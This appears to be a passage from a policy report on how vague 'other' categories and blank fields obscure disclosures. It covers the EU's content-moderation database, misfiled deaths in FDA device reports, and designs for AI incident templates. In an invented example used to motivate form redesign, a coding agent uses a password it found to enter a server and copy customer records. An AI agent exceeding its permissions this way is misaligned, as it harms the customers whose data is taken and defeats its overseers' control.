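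The Commission changed the categories on 1 July 2025 to match its new templates for transparency reports, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made compulsory from the same day. It renamed the catch-all "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which makes its residual role clearer. It added categories for consumer information, cyber violence, cyber violence against women and complaints that don't specify what was illegal. It also removed "Non-consensual behaviour" and "Pornography or sexualized content".

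The removal of the pornography category probably pushed some statements into the catch-all. *Transparency reports 2 categories names*, a list that the trading platform eToro published in February 2025, still had the keyword "adult sexual material" under pornography. Ranucci and colleagues report that it is now a sub-category of the catch-all. A platform that removes legal pornography under its own rules therefore seems to have lost the category that fitted best. The effect could be large for Pinterest, which cited adult content in 87.4 percent of its statements based on terms in the November 2023 sample. If the catch-all's share of Pinterest's statements jumped in July 2025, the new form could fully explain the jump.

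The new consumer information category may have had the opposite effect, because it gave platforms a named place for some commercial violations. By August 2026 it was the third most common category in the database, but the ranking doesn't show where platforms would have filed those statements under the old form.

Neither of the 2026 studies gives the catch-all category's share of statements before and after the revision. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci examined 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, but focused on timing, automation and whether the database matched the platforms' transparency reports. The comparison could be made with data from a website called *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, which compiles monthly counts by category since September 2023 for the 60 platforms that file nearly all statements.

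A single before-and-after percentage for the whole database would be misleading. Google Shopping alone filed 67.8 percent of all statements in the first 100 days, so a change in how it labels product listings could hide changes at every social network. Researchers would have to compare each platform individually and count pornography separately.

Platforms also leave many decisions out of the database. In its transparency report for the second half of 2025, YouTube counted about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, excluding advertisements, but it filed only about 170,000 matching statements. X reported almost 21 million such actions and filed only about 220,000 statements of any kind. The two records may count actions differently, but the gaps are so large that the share of statements in the catch-all category would describe only a small and possibly unusual part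 of either platform's moderation.

### Why the categories may encourage platforms to choose "other"

Most researchers have taken vague statements as a sign that platforms do the minimum. Ranucci and colleagues investigated whether the categories are also a cause, by checking how well they fit the rules that platforms enforce. In July 2026 they downloaded the terms and conditions of 31 large online services from a Commission archive and kept 447 documents in English. They split the documents into passages of up to 8,000 characters and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, compare each passage with all 17 categories. The model could assign several categories or none, and had to quote the words that justified each one.

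The model assigned 6,225 labels, of which 1,330 (21.4 percent) were the catch-all. The next most common category, intellectual property, had 753. The catch-all was the only category that the model found in the terms of all 31 services. The study labeled written rules and did not weight them by how often platforms enforce them, so the 21.4 percent can't be used as the catch-all's share of decisions in the database.

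The paper's best evidence is that several of the catch-all's sub-categories on the form overlap with named categories. "Goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform" overlaps with the category for unsafe and prohibited products. "Age-specific restrictions" overlaps with "Age-specific restrictions concerning minors", under "Protection of minors". The researchers also see an overlap with "Cyber violence", presumably because both deal with sexual images, but this is less convincing because most adult material has nothing to do with violence.

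The catch-all would overlap with the other categories even if the Commission rewrote every sub-category. Suppose a marketplace bans counterfeit handbags in its terms and removes a listing for one. The listing both infringes a trademark and violates the marketplace's terms. Whenever a platform enforces a specific rule in its terms, it can accurately report the violation under either the specific category or the catch-all. The catch-all is vaguer and safer for the platform, like the generic warnings in model cards. Form designers normally try to keep categories from overlapping to avoid giving people this choice.

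The Commission's documentation encourages platforms to be as specific as possible, and by that standard filing the handbag under "other" is a mistake. Ranucci and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that platforms have no rule for choosing between the two descriptions. But the catch-all's old name, "Scope of platform service", did not show that it was a last resort, and the form accepts either answer.

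Some platform rules have no obvious place among the named categories, such as rules about who may open an account, how sellers prove their identity and what an advertisement may look like. Breaking these rules need not harm anyone. In the November 2023 sample, Google Shopping's most common reason for acting was promotional text over a product photo, at 37 percent of its statements. The model matched Wikipedia's terms to only two of the 14 named categories, which suggests that an encyclopedia and a shopping site need different lists of categories.

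### How much weight the study can bear

The study's measurements are much weaker than the argument about overlap. To test the model, one of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing its answers. She had no formal legal training and knew what the study was about, and nobody else labelled the same passages. For the 14 named categories, the model's precision was 0.298, meaning she agreed with about three in ten of its labels. The model found only 42.5 percent of the labels she had chosen.

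The model did even worse on the catch-all, with a precision of 0.12. By her reading, it assigned that label wrongly 23 times, which implies that she agreed with about three of its 26 uses. This undermines one of the paper's arguments, that even a model with no legal risk to avoid chose the catch-all more than any other category. The researchers acknowledge that the model assigned too many labels and that its preference for the catch-all could be a bias.

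When the reader rejected the catch-all, she usually chose a named category instead. This suggests that a person, and therefore a platform, could often find a more specific label than the model did. One reader's judgements on 75 passages are only slight evidence against the idea that the form leaves platforms little choice but to use the catch-all.

The paper's text and table also give different figures for how the categories vary between types of service. Unsafe products account for 17.5 percent of the labels on shopping sites' terms and 0.2 percent on adult sites' in the text, but 20.5 and 0.4 percent in the table. For harm to civic discourse in the terms of Meta's services, the figure is 9.9 percent in the text and 15.6 percent in the table. Both versions support the point that shopping sites and adult sites have different rules, but the individual percentages are not reliable enough to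 quote until the researchers correct them.

### Concealment or poor form design

Poor form design explains some of the catch-all entries. The form gave Meta no value for accounts, and platforms that remove legal pornography appear to have lost their named category in 2025. Poor design can't explain the blank keyword fields, the missing languages or Pinterest's failure to distinguish images from videos, because the form had a place for each of these answers. Confidentiality doesn't explain much either, since a scammer would learn almost nothing about how a platform detects scams from a label such as "Scams and/or fraud".

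Platforms could still have made those omissions to save work rather than to conceal anything. Each platform has its own internal codes for rule violations, and somebody has to match each code to the EU's list. Sending many codes to one broad category takes less work, and platforms face no obvious penalty for doing so. Showing concealment would also require evidence that a platform wanted to keep the specific problem from the public.

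In the database's early months, the company Checkstep, which offers a report on TikTok's statements, noticed that TikTok seemed to have changed how it used the labels "Illegal or harmful speech" and "Scope of platform service" on 24 October. Checkstep wondered whether TikTok wanted to hide how much harmful speech it was removing. Its only evidence was the timing, and TikTok might equally have been correcting an early mistake.

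Other fields in TikTok's statements make it less likely that the company used the catch-all to hide removals deliberately. In November 2023, TikTok named harassment and bullying as the rule broken in 32.9 percent of its statements based on terms, and hateful behaviour in another 8 percent. A company that wanted to hide its removals of harmful speech would probably not name the rule in another public field of the same record. But TikTok gave only "Community Guidelines" in 26.1 percent of these statements, which is about as vague as the catch-all.

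Researchers could test this with public data by comparing the two fields in each statement. If TikTok often wrote "Harassment and Bullying" and then chose the catch-all, it was misfiling, because it had identified the problem and the form had a more specific category. If the catch-all appeared mainly alongside "Community Guidelines", the public record would contain nothing more specific to compare it with. Trujillo and colleagues couldn't make this comparison in their first study because they used a smaller version of the data without the main free-text fields.

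Researchers could also ask volunteers to share the notices that platforms send them, which the DSA requires to be clear and specific. If a platform told a user that it removed a post as hate speech but listed the decision only as "other" in the public database, the notice would show that the platform knew more than it published.

The most direct evidence would be the tables that platforms use to convert their internal codes into EU categories, along with any record of who changed them and why. YouTube's remark about its unfinished keywords suggests that it has such a table. Outside researchers can't make a company hand one over, but the Commission has investigative powers under the DSA. If a platform converted an internal code for hate speech to the catch-all, the Commission could ask why. Better EU categories would not make the public entries more specific, though, if moderators had recorded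 only "policy violation".

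## Deaths filed under other categories in US medical device reports

Researchers could look for misfiling in TikTok's statements by comparing two fields of the same record. Others have done this with US medical device reports and found thousands of deaths under milder labels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes these reports in its MAUDE database. Each report has a code for the type of event and a free-text narrative of what happened. A 2021 study searched the narratives for patients who had died and estimated that 17 percent of these deaths had a code other than "death".

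Most of the reports are about ordinary devices such as heart pumps and dialysis supplies, but companies use the same form for devices that contain AI.

### How the form records a death

Under FDA's *Attachment C Summary MDR Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals and importers must also report, and doctors and patients can file voluntarily. But manufacturers file over 95 percent of the reports, according to MedTech Dive's article on the 2021 study, so the company that made the device nearly always chooses the code.

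The current instructions for the form (FDA, 2025) give manufacturers three event types: death, serious injury and malfunction. A fourth box is for reports that summarise several events. The manufacturer also records the patient's outcome, chooses detailed codes for what went wrong, and writes the narrative. For devices, the filer may choose "other" as the outcome only if no named outcome applies, and must then describe the outcome in the narrative.

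FDA has an unusual rule that if nobody knows why a patient died, the filer should report a death, the most serious category, rather than use a residual one. However, FDA words the rule differently in the two parts of its instructions and on its web page *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

| Where FDA gives the rule | When to choose "death" |
|---|---|
| Instructions for the patient's outcome | Death was an outcome of the event, or its cause is unknown; not if nobody suspects a link to the product |
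| Instructions for the event type | Only for "a device-related death" |
| Web page about the database | Only if the filer believes that the device was, or may have been, a factor |

A manufacturer that doesn't know why a patient died should mark death as the outcome. But it could read the second instruction as a reason to choose "malfunction" as the event type, which is what the study of misfiled deaths looked at.

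Blank fields are even harder to interpret. FDA tells filers to leave a section blank if the information is unknown, unavailable or not applicable, and the public database doesn't display empty fields. Readers can't tell which of these reasons applied, or whether the manufacturer skipped the question. This affects many reports. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a 2025 study in the medical journal The BMJ that checked whether manufacturers had met the 30-day deadline. They filed 71 percent of reports on time and 13.6 percent late. For the other 15.5 percent, the manufacturer's data were missing or invalid.

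### What researchers found in the narratives

*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) used software to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms that suggest a death, such as "patient expired". The search flagged 290,141 reports. Filers had coded 151,145 of these as deaths and the other 138,996 as injury, malfunction or other, or had given them no code at all.

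Search terms can wrongly flag a report because its narrative mentions a battery that died or a fault that could have caused a death. The researchers therefore read a random sample of 1,000 flagged reports without the death code. According to the narratives, the patient had died in 23 percent of them. The researchers also read selected reports for 62 death-related terms.

If the sample is typical, about 31,552 of the 138,996 reports describe a death. Adding the 151,145 reports that filers coded as deaths gives a total of roughly 182,700 deaths, of which 17 percent were filed under another code. With the margin of error, that share is between 16 and 19 percent.

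Some later accounts confuse the two percentages. *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, gives 23 percent as the share of deaths with the wrong code. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* makes the same mistake with "nearly one-quarter". The 23 percent is the share of flagged reports without a death code that described a death. The other 77 percent were false alarms, so a count based on the software alone would have been more than four times the correct number.

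The software may also have missed deaths that filers described in unexpected words. *Algorithms, analysis and adverse events* describes a similar search that ICIJ ran for its investigation of medical implants. ICIJ started with 121 death-related terms, then used the narratives of correctly coded deaths to expand the list to more than 3,400 phrases. An earlier study of 10,558 reports on two heart valve devices also searched for "hospice" and "comfort care". The study found hundreds of reports that may have had the wrong code, according to MassDevice, a trade publication.

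### Why the record is strong evidence of misfiling but not of intent

In most of the other cases, outsiders needed a second source, such as Tesla's later release of its crash narratives or METR's access to Anthropic's internal reports, to learn what a company had left out. In these MAUDE reports, the manufacturer described the death but selected a milder code, even though the form had a box for deaths. The report itself therefore shows that the manufacturer knew about the death.

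The comparison depends on FDA publishing the narratives. FDA replaces trade secrets with "(b)(4)" and personal or medical details with "(b)(6)", so readers can see where text is missing and why. It also tells filers to keep such information out of the main narrative and provides other fields for it when it is essential. Lalani and colleagues could not have searched the narratives if manufacturers could withhold them entirely, as Tesla did.

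The FDA disputed the study's conclusion. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency reviews all reports, not just those coded as deaths, and that the word "death" has to be read in context. The spokesperson added that many of the reports were about Class III devices, the highest-risk group, whose users are often very ill and may die of their underlying disease. According to a news account quoted by the law firm Patrick Malone & Associates, Class III devices accounted for about 56 percent of the reports involving deaths. Heart pumps alone made up 13.3 percent of the flagged reports.

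Reading the sample by hand answers the objection about the word "death", but it doesn't establish what caused each death. Suppose the alarm on a heart pump fails, a nurse replaces the part, and the patient dies of an infection a week later. If the doctors are sure the infection caused the death, "malfunction" is the right code. If they can't rule out the failed alarm as a cause, the manufacturer should report a death. Lalani and colleagues measured how often the narrative recorded a patient's death, so their 17 percent may include deaths that had nothing to do with the device.

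The narratives often don't establish what caused a death. *Procedure-Related Mortality in Aspiration Thrombectomy for Pulmonary Embolism* reviewed reports of deaths linked to devices that remove blood clots from the lungs, and had to leave several causes as indeterminate because the reports lacked clinical details. Under FDA's rule, though, an unknown cause is a reason to choose "death", so this uncertainty doesn't justify a milder code.

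Some wrong codes may be out of date. A manufacturer might report an injury and learn a month later that the patient has died. FDA asks for only new or corrected information in a follow-up report, and the public database adds the new text to the old narrative. If the manufacturer describes the death but forgets to change the event type, the record will look as if the company knew about the death from the start and still called it an injury.

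A manufacturer that files a death under another category but describes it in the public narrative might hope to attract less attention from FDA while still being able to say that it disclosed the death. Madris Kinard, a former FDA analyst and co-author of the study, has said that the agency reads deaths first and can take weeks or months to reach injuries and malfunctions. MD+DI (2016), which reported this under her earlier name, Madris Tomes, also cited a 2010 inspector general's finding that the system randomly chose one in ten malfunction reports for review. Kinard's company sells software for searching device reports, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

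FDA's statement that it reviews everything could be true even if some reviews are brief or automated. The industry blog MedDeviceGuide's *FDA MAUDE adverse event medical device safety trends analysis 2026* (2026) counts 2.89 million reports in 2025, up from 1.57 million in 2020. With that many reports, a milder code could plausibly delay the discovery of a dangerous device, even if nobody chose the code for that purpose.

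Searching narratives also can't find events that manufacturers never reported. Lalani and colleagues give the example of Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women told the manufacturer about adverse events, but FDA received only 1,023 reports.

### Reports on AI-enabled devices

Event codes have been at least as unreliable for devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) found the code "malfunction" on 91 percent of the MAUDE reports it examined for these devices. Only two, or 0.21 percent, had the code "death", which implies a total of roughly 950 reports.

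Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose monitor, and according to both narratives, the device was not responsible. In one, a woman called the company in November 2018 to report that her husband had died, and his death was later found to be unrelated. The company may have followed the rule for unknown causes when she called and then left the code unchanged. Counting deaths by code would therefore wrongly include both. Lalani and colleagues' estimate treats every report with the death code as a real device report of a death, so wrongly applied death codes matter for their kind of study too, although these two patients had died and only the link to the device was wrong.

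The paper describes many other reports whose codes don't seem to match their narratives, and partly attributes this to the categories themselves. "Malfunction" is a named option, but when it covers 91 percent of reports, it is little more informative than "other". The label could mean that an app froze or that software missed a tumour. The form's detailed problem codes can narrow this down if the manufacturer chooses a specific one.

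The event types fit a gradual loss of accuracy particularly poorly. Such a loss can happen when an AI system is used with patients or equipment unlike those in its training data. Suppose a program that looks for strokes on brain scans normally misses 4 in 100 strokes. A hospital buys a new scanner, and the program starts to miss 8 in 100. Doctors catch most of the extra misses, and each one looks like the kind of error the program has always made. Someone would have to count errors over hundreds of scans to notice the problem.

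MAUDE can't do that. FDA warns that the reports are not meant for calculating how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often people use each device. A hospital that noticed the decline could describe it in a narrative, but the manufacturer would still have to file it as a malfunction, the same category as frozen screens and broken cables. If nobody noticed, there would be no report. The main cause in this case is that FDA designed the system around single events that someone can recognise when they happen.

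### What FDA has changed

FDA appears to have removed the catch-all event type "other" from the form. The FDA (2009) edition seems to have included it, but the 2025 instructions don't list it. MedDeviceGuide still found "other" and "no answer provided" among the values in data for 2020 to 2025, which include reports from people who don't fill in the manufacturers' section.

Removing the "other" category does not address deaths filed under "injury" or "malfunction". It could even make unusual events harder to find, since manufacturers now have to put them in one of the named categories.

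The agency has also added structured fields that show whether a report summarises several events and how many, according to TechNation. This is a clear improvement, because counting each report as one event gives too low a total if some reports cover dozens.

FDA has done less about how manufacturers choose the event type. Its main guidance for them, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), is older than the study of misfiled deaths. After the study came out, FDA asked its lead author for the reports so it could evaluate them itself. On its web page about the database, FDA now argues, much as its spokesperson did in 2021, that a narrative can mention a death without being a report of one.

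Researchers have suggested other changes. Lalani and colleagues want doctors, hospitals and patients to report directly to FDA, so that it depends less on manufacturers. Kinard thinks the agency should run its own language-processing searches. One of the BMJ researchers proposed making the date on which a manufacturer learned of an event a mandatory field (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025). That would make late reports easier to identify but wouldn't explain why they were late. The BMJ researchers could not determine the reason, according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher.

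## Designing templates that keep residual categories small and checkable

Deleting "other" from a form, as FDA appears to have done, doesn't make filers more specific. A better template makes a precise answer about as easy to give as a vague one. It also collects enough facts alongside a vague answer for a reader to notice that a better one was available. Accountants, bank regulators and public health agencies have tried to build such forms for years, and both their failures and their successes are useful. Their methods can't help with an event that nobody has to report, so a closed list like California's would first need a residual option.

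### State which category takes priority

If two categories fit the same event, a filer can choose the vaguer or milder one without writing anything false, as platforms can in the EU's moderation database. A designer can prevent this by making the categories mutually exclusive or publishing an order of priority.

Exclusive categories work best when each case has one main cause. *Public health utility of cause of death data* reports that the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates what people die of, uses a hierarchy of causes with no overlaps or gaps. AI incidents are harder to sort. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, was both a security breach and a loss of control, so an order of priority would suit such events better.

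Accounting has a working example in *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, a standard from the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules most countries use. Under it, a company first sets aside the income and expenses of any business it is disposing of, then its income taxes. It sorts the rest into investing and financing, and whatever remains counts as operating. The tax on a factory that the company is selling could fit under two headings, but it goes with the business being sold because that category comes first.

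"Operating" is therefore a residual category, and the board chose this deliberately. New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, the XRB, has published the board's reasons: nobody could write a direct definition of operating profit that suited every company, and investing and financing take less judgement to recognise. A large residual category does little harm if everything in it has something in common.

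An incident form should rank its categories from most to least serious, so that an incident involving both unauthorised access to another organisation's systems and a service failure is filed under unauthorised access. A count by category then misses the service failure. A second field could record it, but the field would have to be compulsory, since platforms almost never fill in the EU database's optional second category.

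### Allow "other" only with a reason

If filers must explain why no named option fits, they have to read the options first, and a reviewer can check their explanation. Under IFRS 18, a company may label an item "other" only if it can't find a more informative label. It must then be as precise as it can, for example by writing "other finance expenses". If the total is large enough to make readers wonder what it contains, the company must tell them more. A company with €90 million of small, unrelated costs could state that none is important individually, or that the largest is €6 million for moving offices.

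The IASB also says that vague wording can obscure information, as can scattering a fact through a document or surrounding it with trivia. Critics of long system cards make much the same complaints.

The board wrote these rules after investors complained about large, unexplained "other expenses". Some people wanted a fixed numerical limit, but the board decided that no single limit would suit every company and that an item's importance depends on its nature as well as its size. The nature of an AI incident matters too, because one entry under "other" may be the first case of a new kind of failure. Companies don't have to apply IFRS 18 until their 2027 accounts, so it is too early to tell whether "other" will shrink.

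Filers may also choose a wrong named option to avoid the extra question. New York City's health department had this problem after 2008, when it added a check to its electronic death registration system. Doctors could no longer enter a nonspecific cause, such as septic shock, without also giving the condition behind it, such as a urinary infection. Madsen and Begier (2013), in *Improving Quality of Cause-of-Death Reporting in New York City*, report that doctors concluded that the system did not accept septic shock at all.

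*Survey of New York City Resident Physicians on Cause-of-Death Reporting, 2010* (Wexelman, Eden and Rose, 2013) questioned 521 trainee doctors, and nearly half said they had knowingly reported a wrong cause of death. Among those who gave reasons, 77 percent said the system would not accept the right cause, and the most common substitute was heart disease. The survey may exaggerate the problem, because on average only 19 percent of the trainees in participating programmes replied. Doctors also overused heart disease before the system began checking entries. *An Intervention to Improve Cause-of-Death Reporting* reports that a comparison with medical charts for 2003 showed the city's hospitals had overreported it by 91 percent. But the check clearly gave doctors another reason to write something false, and the city changed the system so that they could override the rejection message.

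Norway's electronic death certificate has a gentler check that prompts doctors for a more specific cause if they enter only a vague one. *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records* (Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 248,000 deaths from 2018 to 2023. Doctors gave a vague or otherwise unusable cause on 25.6 percent of paper certificates and 20.1 percent of electronic ones.

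We can't attribute all of this difference to the prompt. The electronic form also has a menu of suggested causes, the registry offered training with it, and the pandemic may have made doctors more careful. The hospitals that switched first may also have already been better at certifying deaths. Most of the improvement was in mildly vague causes, such as pneumonia with no organism named. The share of deaths with the most misleading codes fell only from 14.2 percent in 2018 to 13.7 percent in 2023. Forthun and colleagues add that a more specific cause isn't necessarily more accurate.

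An AI incident form should ask why the reporter chose "other" but never reject the entry. Regulators should avoid fining companies for using "other", since a company can escape the fine by choosing a wrong category that nobody checks.

### Require key facts whatever the category

A regulator can still find an incident filed under "other" if the form records some facts separately from the category. For an AI incident, these would include which model was involved, whether it did anything it wasn't permitted to do, whether anyone outside the company was affected, and when staff first learned of the incident. A field for who was in control would have separated Tesla's two remote-operator crashes from software failures.

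Since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks have had to file a highly structured report on any cash transaction over $10,000. Frase and Dixon recount in *AI Incident Collection* that criminals found ways to move money without triggering these reports. Someone with $27,000 could, for example, make three deposits of $9,000. A later amendment added the suspicious activity report, which has fixed fields, free-text fields, and categories that the government updates. Banks file it for many reasons, including when they suspect that a customer is splitting up deposits to stay below the limit.

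Frase and Dixon find the newer report, on suspicious transactions, messier and harder to analyse, but much better at catching new kinds of crime. Their example is often more useful for deciding what triggers a report than what goes in it, because the criminals evaded the $10,000 limit, not the form's fields. The government also kept the older report, so it now has both simple data on large cash transactions and richer data on suspicious ones.

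FinCEN's *SAR Stats* (2014), a bulletin from the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, describes the 2012 redesign of the reporting form. A bank that chooses "other" must still complete separate sections on the customer and on where the activity took place. The form has about 70 named types of activity, and each of its new categories has its own "other" option with a 50-character text field. An investigator who sees "other" under fraud at least knows that the bank suspected fraud. Each older form had only one general "other" option, and only two of those forms had a text field beside it.

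People can fill in extra fields vaguely too. On the redesigned form, "See Narrative" was one of the most common entries that casinos typed beside "other". Longer forms also encourage box-ticking. For example, tens of thousands of Hugging Face developers left the template's request for risk details unchanged. Designers can limit both problems by requiring only facts that a reader would act on and asking questions that a stock phrase can't answer.

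*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wanted developers to be able to meet the standard only by being informative, so they dropped prompts such as whether a report describes how the test was developed. Instead, a reviewer checks whether the report gives the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report gets no credit, half credit for the minimum or full credit on each. The information must be in the report itself, so a link to another paper doesn't count.

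*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, which left 23 to compare. Sixteen were each met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Anthropic, for example, described a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested simple recall or complex planning.

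One of their examples shows how much a comparison between models can depend on a detail of method. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's makers later used a harder format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI hid nothing, since it had stated which format it used and the makers had not yet published their recommended method. But readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

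STREAM covers only how well a developer reports its tests, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks. Reviewing reports this way also takes work. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion separately, then all three discussed any disagreements and occasionally had to vote. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment.

### Separate "none", "unknown", "not tested" and "withheld"

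A blank field can mean that a developer found no problem, couldn't tell, never looked or won't say, and a reader should respond differently to each.

| Answer | What the developer is telling readers | What readers should ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | It looked and found nothing | How hard did it look? |
| Unknown | It looked but can't yet tell | When will it know? |
| Not tested | It did not look | Why not, and does anyone else plan to? |
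| Withheld | It knows but won't publish the answer | Who has seen the answer? |

FinCEN (2026) marks the most important fields with an asterisk in its instructions for the bank form. A bank that lacks the information must still complete these fields, by ticking "Unknown" where the form allows this. It may not type "UNKNOWN", "NONE" or "NOT APPLICABLE" into any field, so a search for missing answers doesn't have to cover every spelling. A blank in a field without an asterisk, though, still means that the bank doesn't know. Blankvoort and colleagues similarly recommend that companies filling in the EU's training-data template state explicitly when information is unavailable or a field doesn't apply.

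Filers may tick "unknown" to save themselves trouble. *Garbage codes in the Norwegian Cause of Death Registry 1996–2019* distinguishes doctors who lack the information to name a cause of death from those who have it but fill in the certificate badly. The code alone doesn't show which happened. A false "unknown" is still easier to challenge than a blank, because it is a claim that an internal email could disprove.

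An answer of "unknown" should also have a follow-up date. In the New York survey, only 21 percent of doctors knew they could describe a cause of death as "probable", "presumed" or "undetermined", and only 3 percent had ever corrected a certificate when new information arrived. Filers need to know that uncertain answers are acceptable, and somebody has to remind them when a follow-up is due.

### One field before and after a redesign

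In the invented case of the coding agent that copied customer records, the company chose "other" because the menu had no option for unauthorised access. The redesigned field adds follow-up questions but keeps the same menu, because a designer can't foresee every event.

| Question | Answer on the original form | Answer on the redesigned form |
|---|---|---|
| What type of event was it? | Other | Other |
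| Which named type comes closest, and why doesn't it fit? | Not asked | Privacy complaint; nobody has complained, and the agent also entered a server |
| Did the system do anything it had no permission to do? | Not asked | Yes |
| Was anyone outside the company affected? | Not asked | Yes; number unknown, update due 20 March |
| When did it happen, and when did staff find out? | Not asked | 3 March; 6 March |
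| What happened? | The agent "behaved unexpectedly in its test environment" | The agent logged in with a password it had found and copied customer records |

The event is still under "other", but a regulator can now search for every case in which a system exceeded its permissions and affected outsiders. The company might still write a vague account in the last row, but to hide the break-in completely it would have to falsely answer "no" to two direct questions. The redesign requires four more answers from the company, most of which it needs for its own investigation anyway.

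### Label each redaction

When a developer removes text, it should say what kind of information is missing, why, and who outside the company has read the original. Readers can then judge whether the reason fits the content. For example, a label might read, "We removed about 150 words on one incident during internal use because the weakness is not yet fixed. An outside evaluator has read the full text." METR's statements on whether redactions affected its conclusions help readers in a similar way, but they cover a whole document, whereas a label identifies the passage involved.

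STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing credit if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. In a sample answer, McCaslin and colleagues replace dangerous laboratory instructions with a note that four steps totaling about 600 words are missing. The reader can see how long and complex the answer was but can't use it.

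Even a short label could help an attacker, since someone who reads that a weakness is "not yet fixed" knows to look for one. In such cases, the developer could publish a broader description and give the exact one to the outside reader. Frase and Dixon suggest a similar division for incident data, with summaries and trends for the public and the causes of individual incidents for regulators and auditors. This arrangement takes up outside readers' time, and the public can trust a label only as much as it trusts the reader named in it. Labels also can't stop a company from removing too much. But if only ten words were sensitive, a company would find it harder to defend a redaction labeled "about 150 words on one incident" than an unlabeled black box.

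### Read the residual entries on a schedule

Someone should read everything under "other" at fixed intervals and create a named category when the same problem keeps appearing. FinCEN does this with the text that banks type beside "other". On the old forms, banks often entered account takeovers, financial exploitation of elderly people and fraud involving electronic transfers between banks, and the redesigned form has an option for each.

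Filers may not use a new option. Money transfer firms and similar businesses kept typing "account takeover" beside "other" after the form had a named option for it. Other long-standing entries, such as tax fraud, kept appearing under "other" on the new form. FinCEN has also removed options. When it revised the form in 2017, it let filers type the old terms into the "other" fields, so a bank could still report a type of activity that no longer had its own option.

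Every change to a form's categories makes trends harder to follow. FinCEN treated the first data from its redesigned form as a new baseline and published no direct comparisons with earlier years. Accounting has a better approach, because IFRS 18 requires a company that changes how it classifies an item to reclassify the previous year's figures too, where practicable, and explain the change. An incident database could also reclassify its earlier reports if it kept the original descriptions of incidents and recorded which version of the form each filer used.

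Frequency shouldn't be the only reason to create a category, because a single serious case may matter more than fifty billing errors. Researchers who study causes of death consider both frequency and seriousness. They call vague or impossible causes "garbage codes" and use the share of deaths with such codes to measure the quality of a country's data. *Improving the quality of cause of death data for public health policy* (Naghavi, Richards and colleagues, 2020) sorts the codes into four levels by how badly they could mislead a health ministry. "Septicaemia" is at the worst level because an infection, a chronic disease or an injury could have caused it. "Unspecified stroke" is at the mildest because the ministry still knows that the person died of a stroke.

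*A composite metric for assessing data on mortality and causes of death* also gives more weight to codes that contain no information. Its exact weights are arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and any scoring system for AI incidents would probably have the same weakness. But even a rough scale would help a regulator decide to read entries marked only "other" before those marked "other, security".

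Reviewing entries takes staff. In Finland, medical examiners read every death certificate and return uninformative ones to the doctor with written instructions. About 10 percent of Finnish deaths have a garbage code, far fewer than in Norway, where the registry asks for more information in about 3 percent of cases. Finland also carries out more forensic autopsies, which may explain part of the difference. An agency that receives a few hundred AI incident reports a year could read them all, but the EU could only sample its billions of moderation decisions.

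### An audit of 200 reports

Suppose an agency receives 200 incident reports in a quarter, 60 of them under "other". Two people read the 60 and agree that 25 fit a named category.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual share | 60 ÷ 200 | 30% | A full reading of the entries under "other" |
| Misfiling rate within "other" | 25 ÷ 60 | 41.7% | Questions to the filers and clearer instructions |
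| Residual share after correction | 35 ÷ 200 | 17.5% | A search for missing categories |

A high residual share could come from a bad menu or a run of unusual events, so it doesn't show wrongdoing and should only prompt the agency to read the entries. The misfiling rate is better evidence of a problem with how companies use the form. If the 25 misfiled reports came from 20 companies, the instructions are probably unclear. If 18 of them came from one company, the agency should ask that company how it chooses categories.

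The remaining 35 reports might justify a new category. If 14 of them describe agents that used passwords they had found, the agency should add "unauthorised access" to the menu. Reclassifying those 14 would leave 21 reports, or 10.5 percent, under "other". The agency should immediately follow up any serious case among the 21, even if it is the only one of its kind.

The agency also needs to check the 140 reports in named categories, because companies that want a low residual share can pick a wrong option. It might read a random 40 and find that four belong in a more serious category. That would suggest about 14 misfiled reports among the 140, though the sample is small and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 30. If this number rises while the residual share falls, the form has only moved the problem into the named categories. The agency shouldn't set a target for the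 residual share, because that would give companies a reason to misfile reports.

### Which rules anyone has tested

Asking for a more specific answer has the most evidence, but the results are mixed. Norway's death certificates improved when doctors began using a form with a prompt, but New York's stricter check led some doctors to report causes of death they thought were wrong. Neither place ran a controlled trial. The Munich experiment with vague messages gives some support to requiring precise answers, but mainly when readers are naive.

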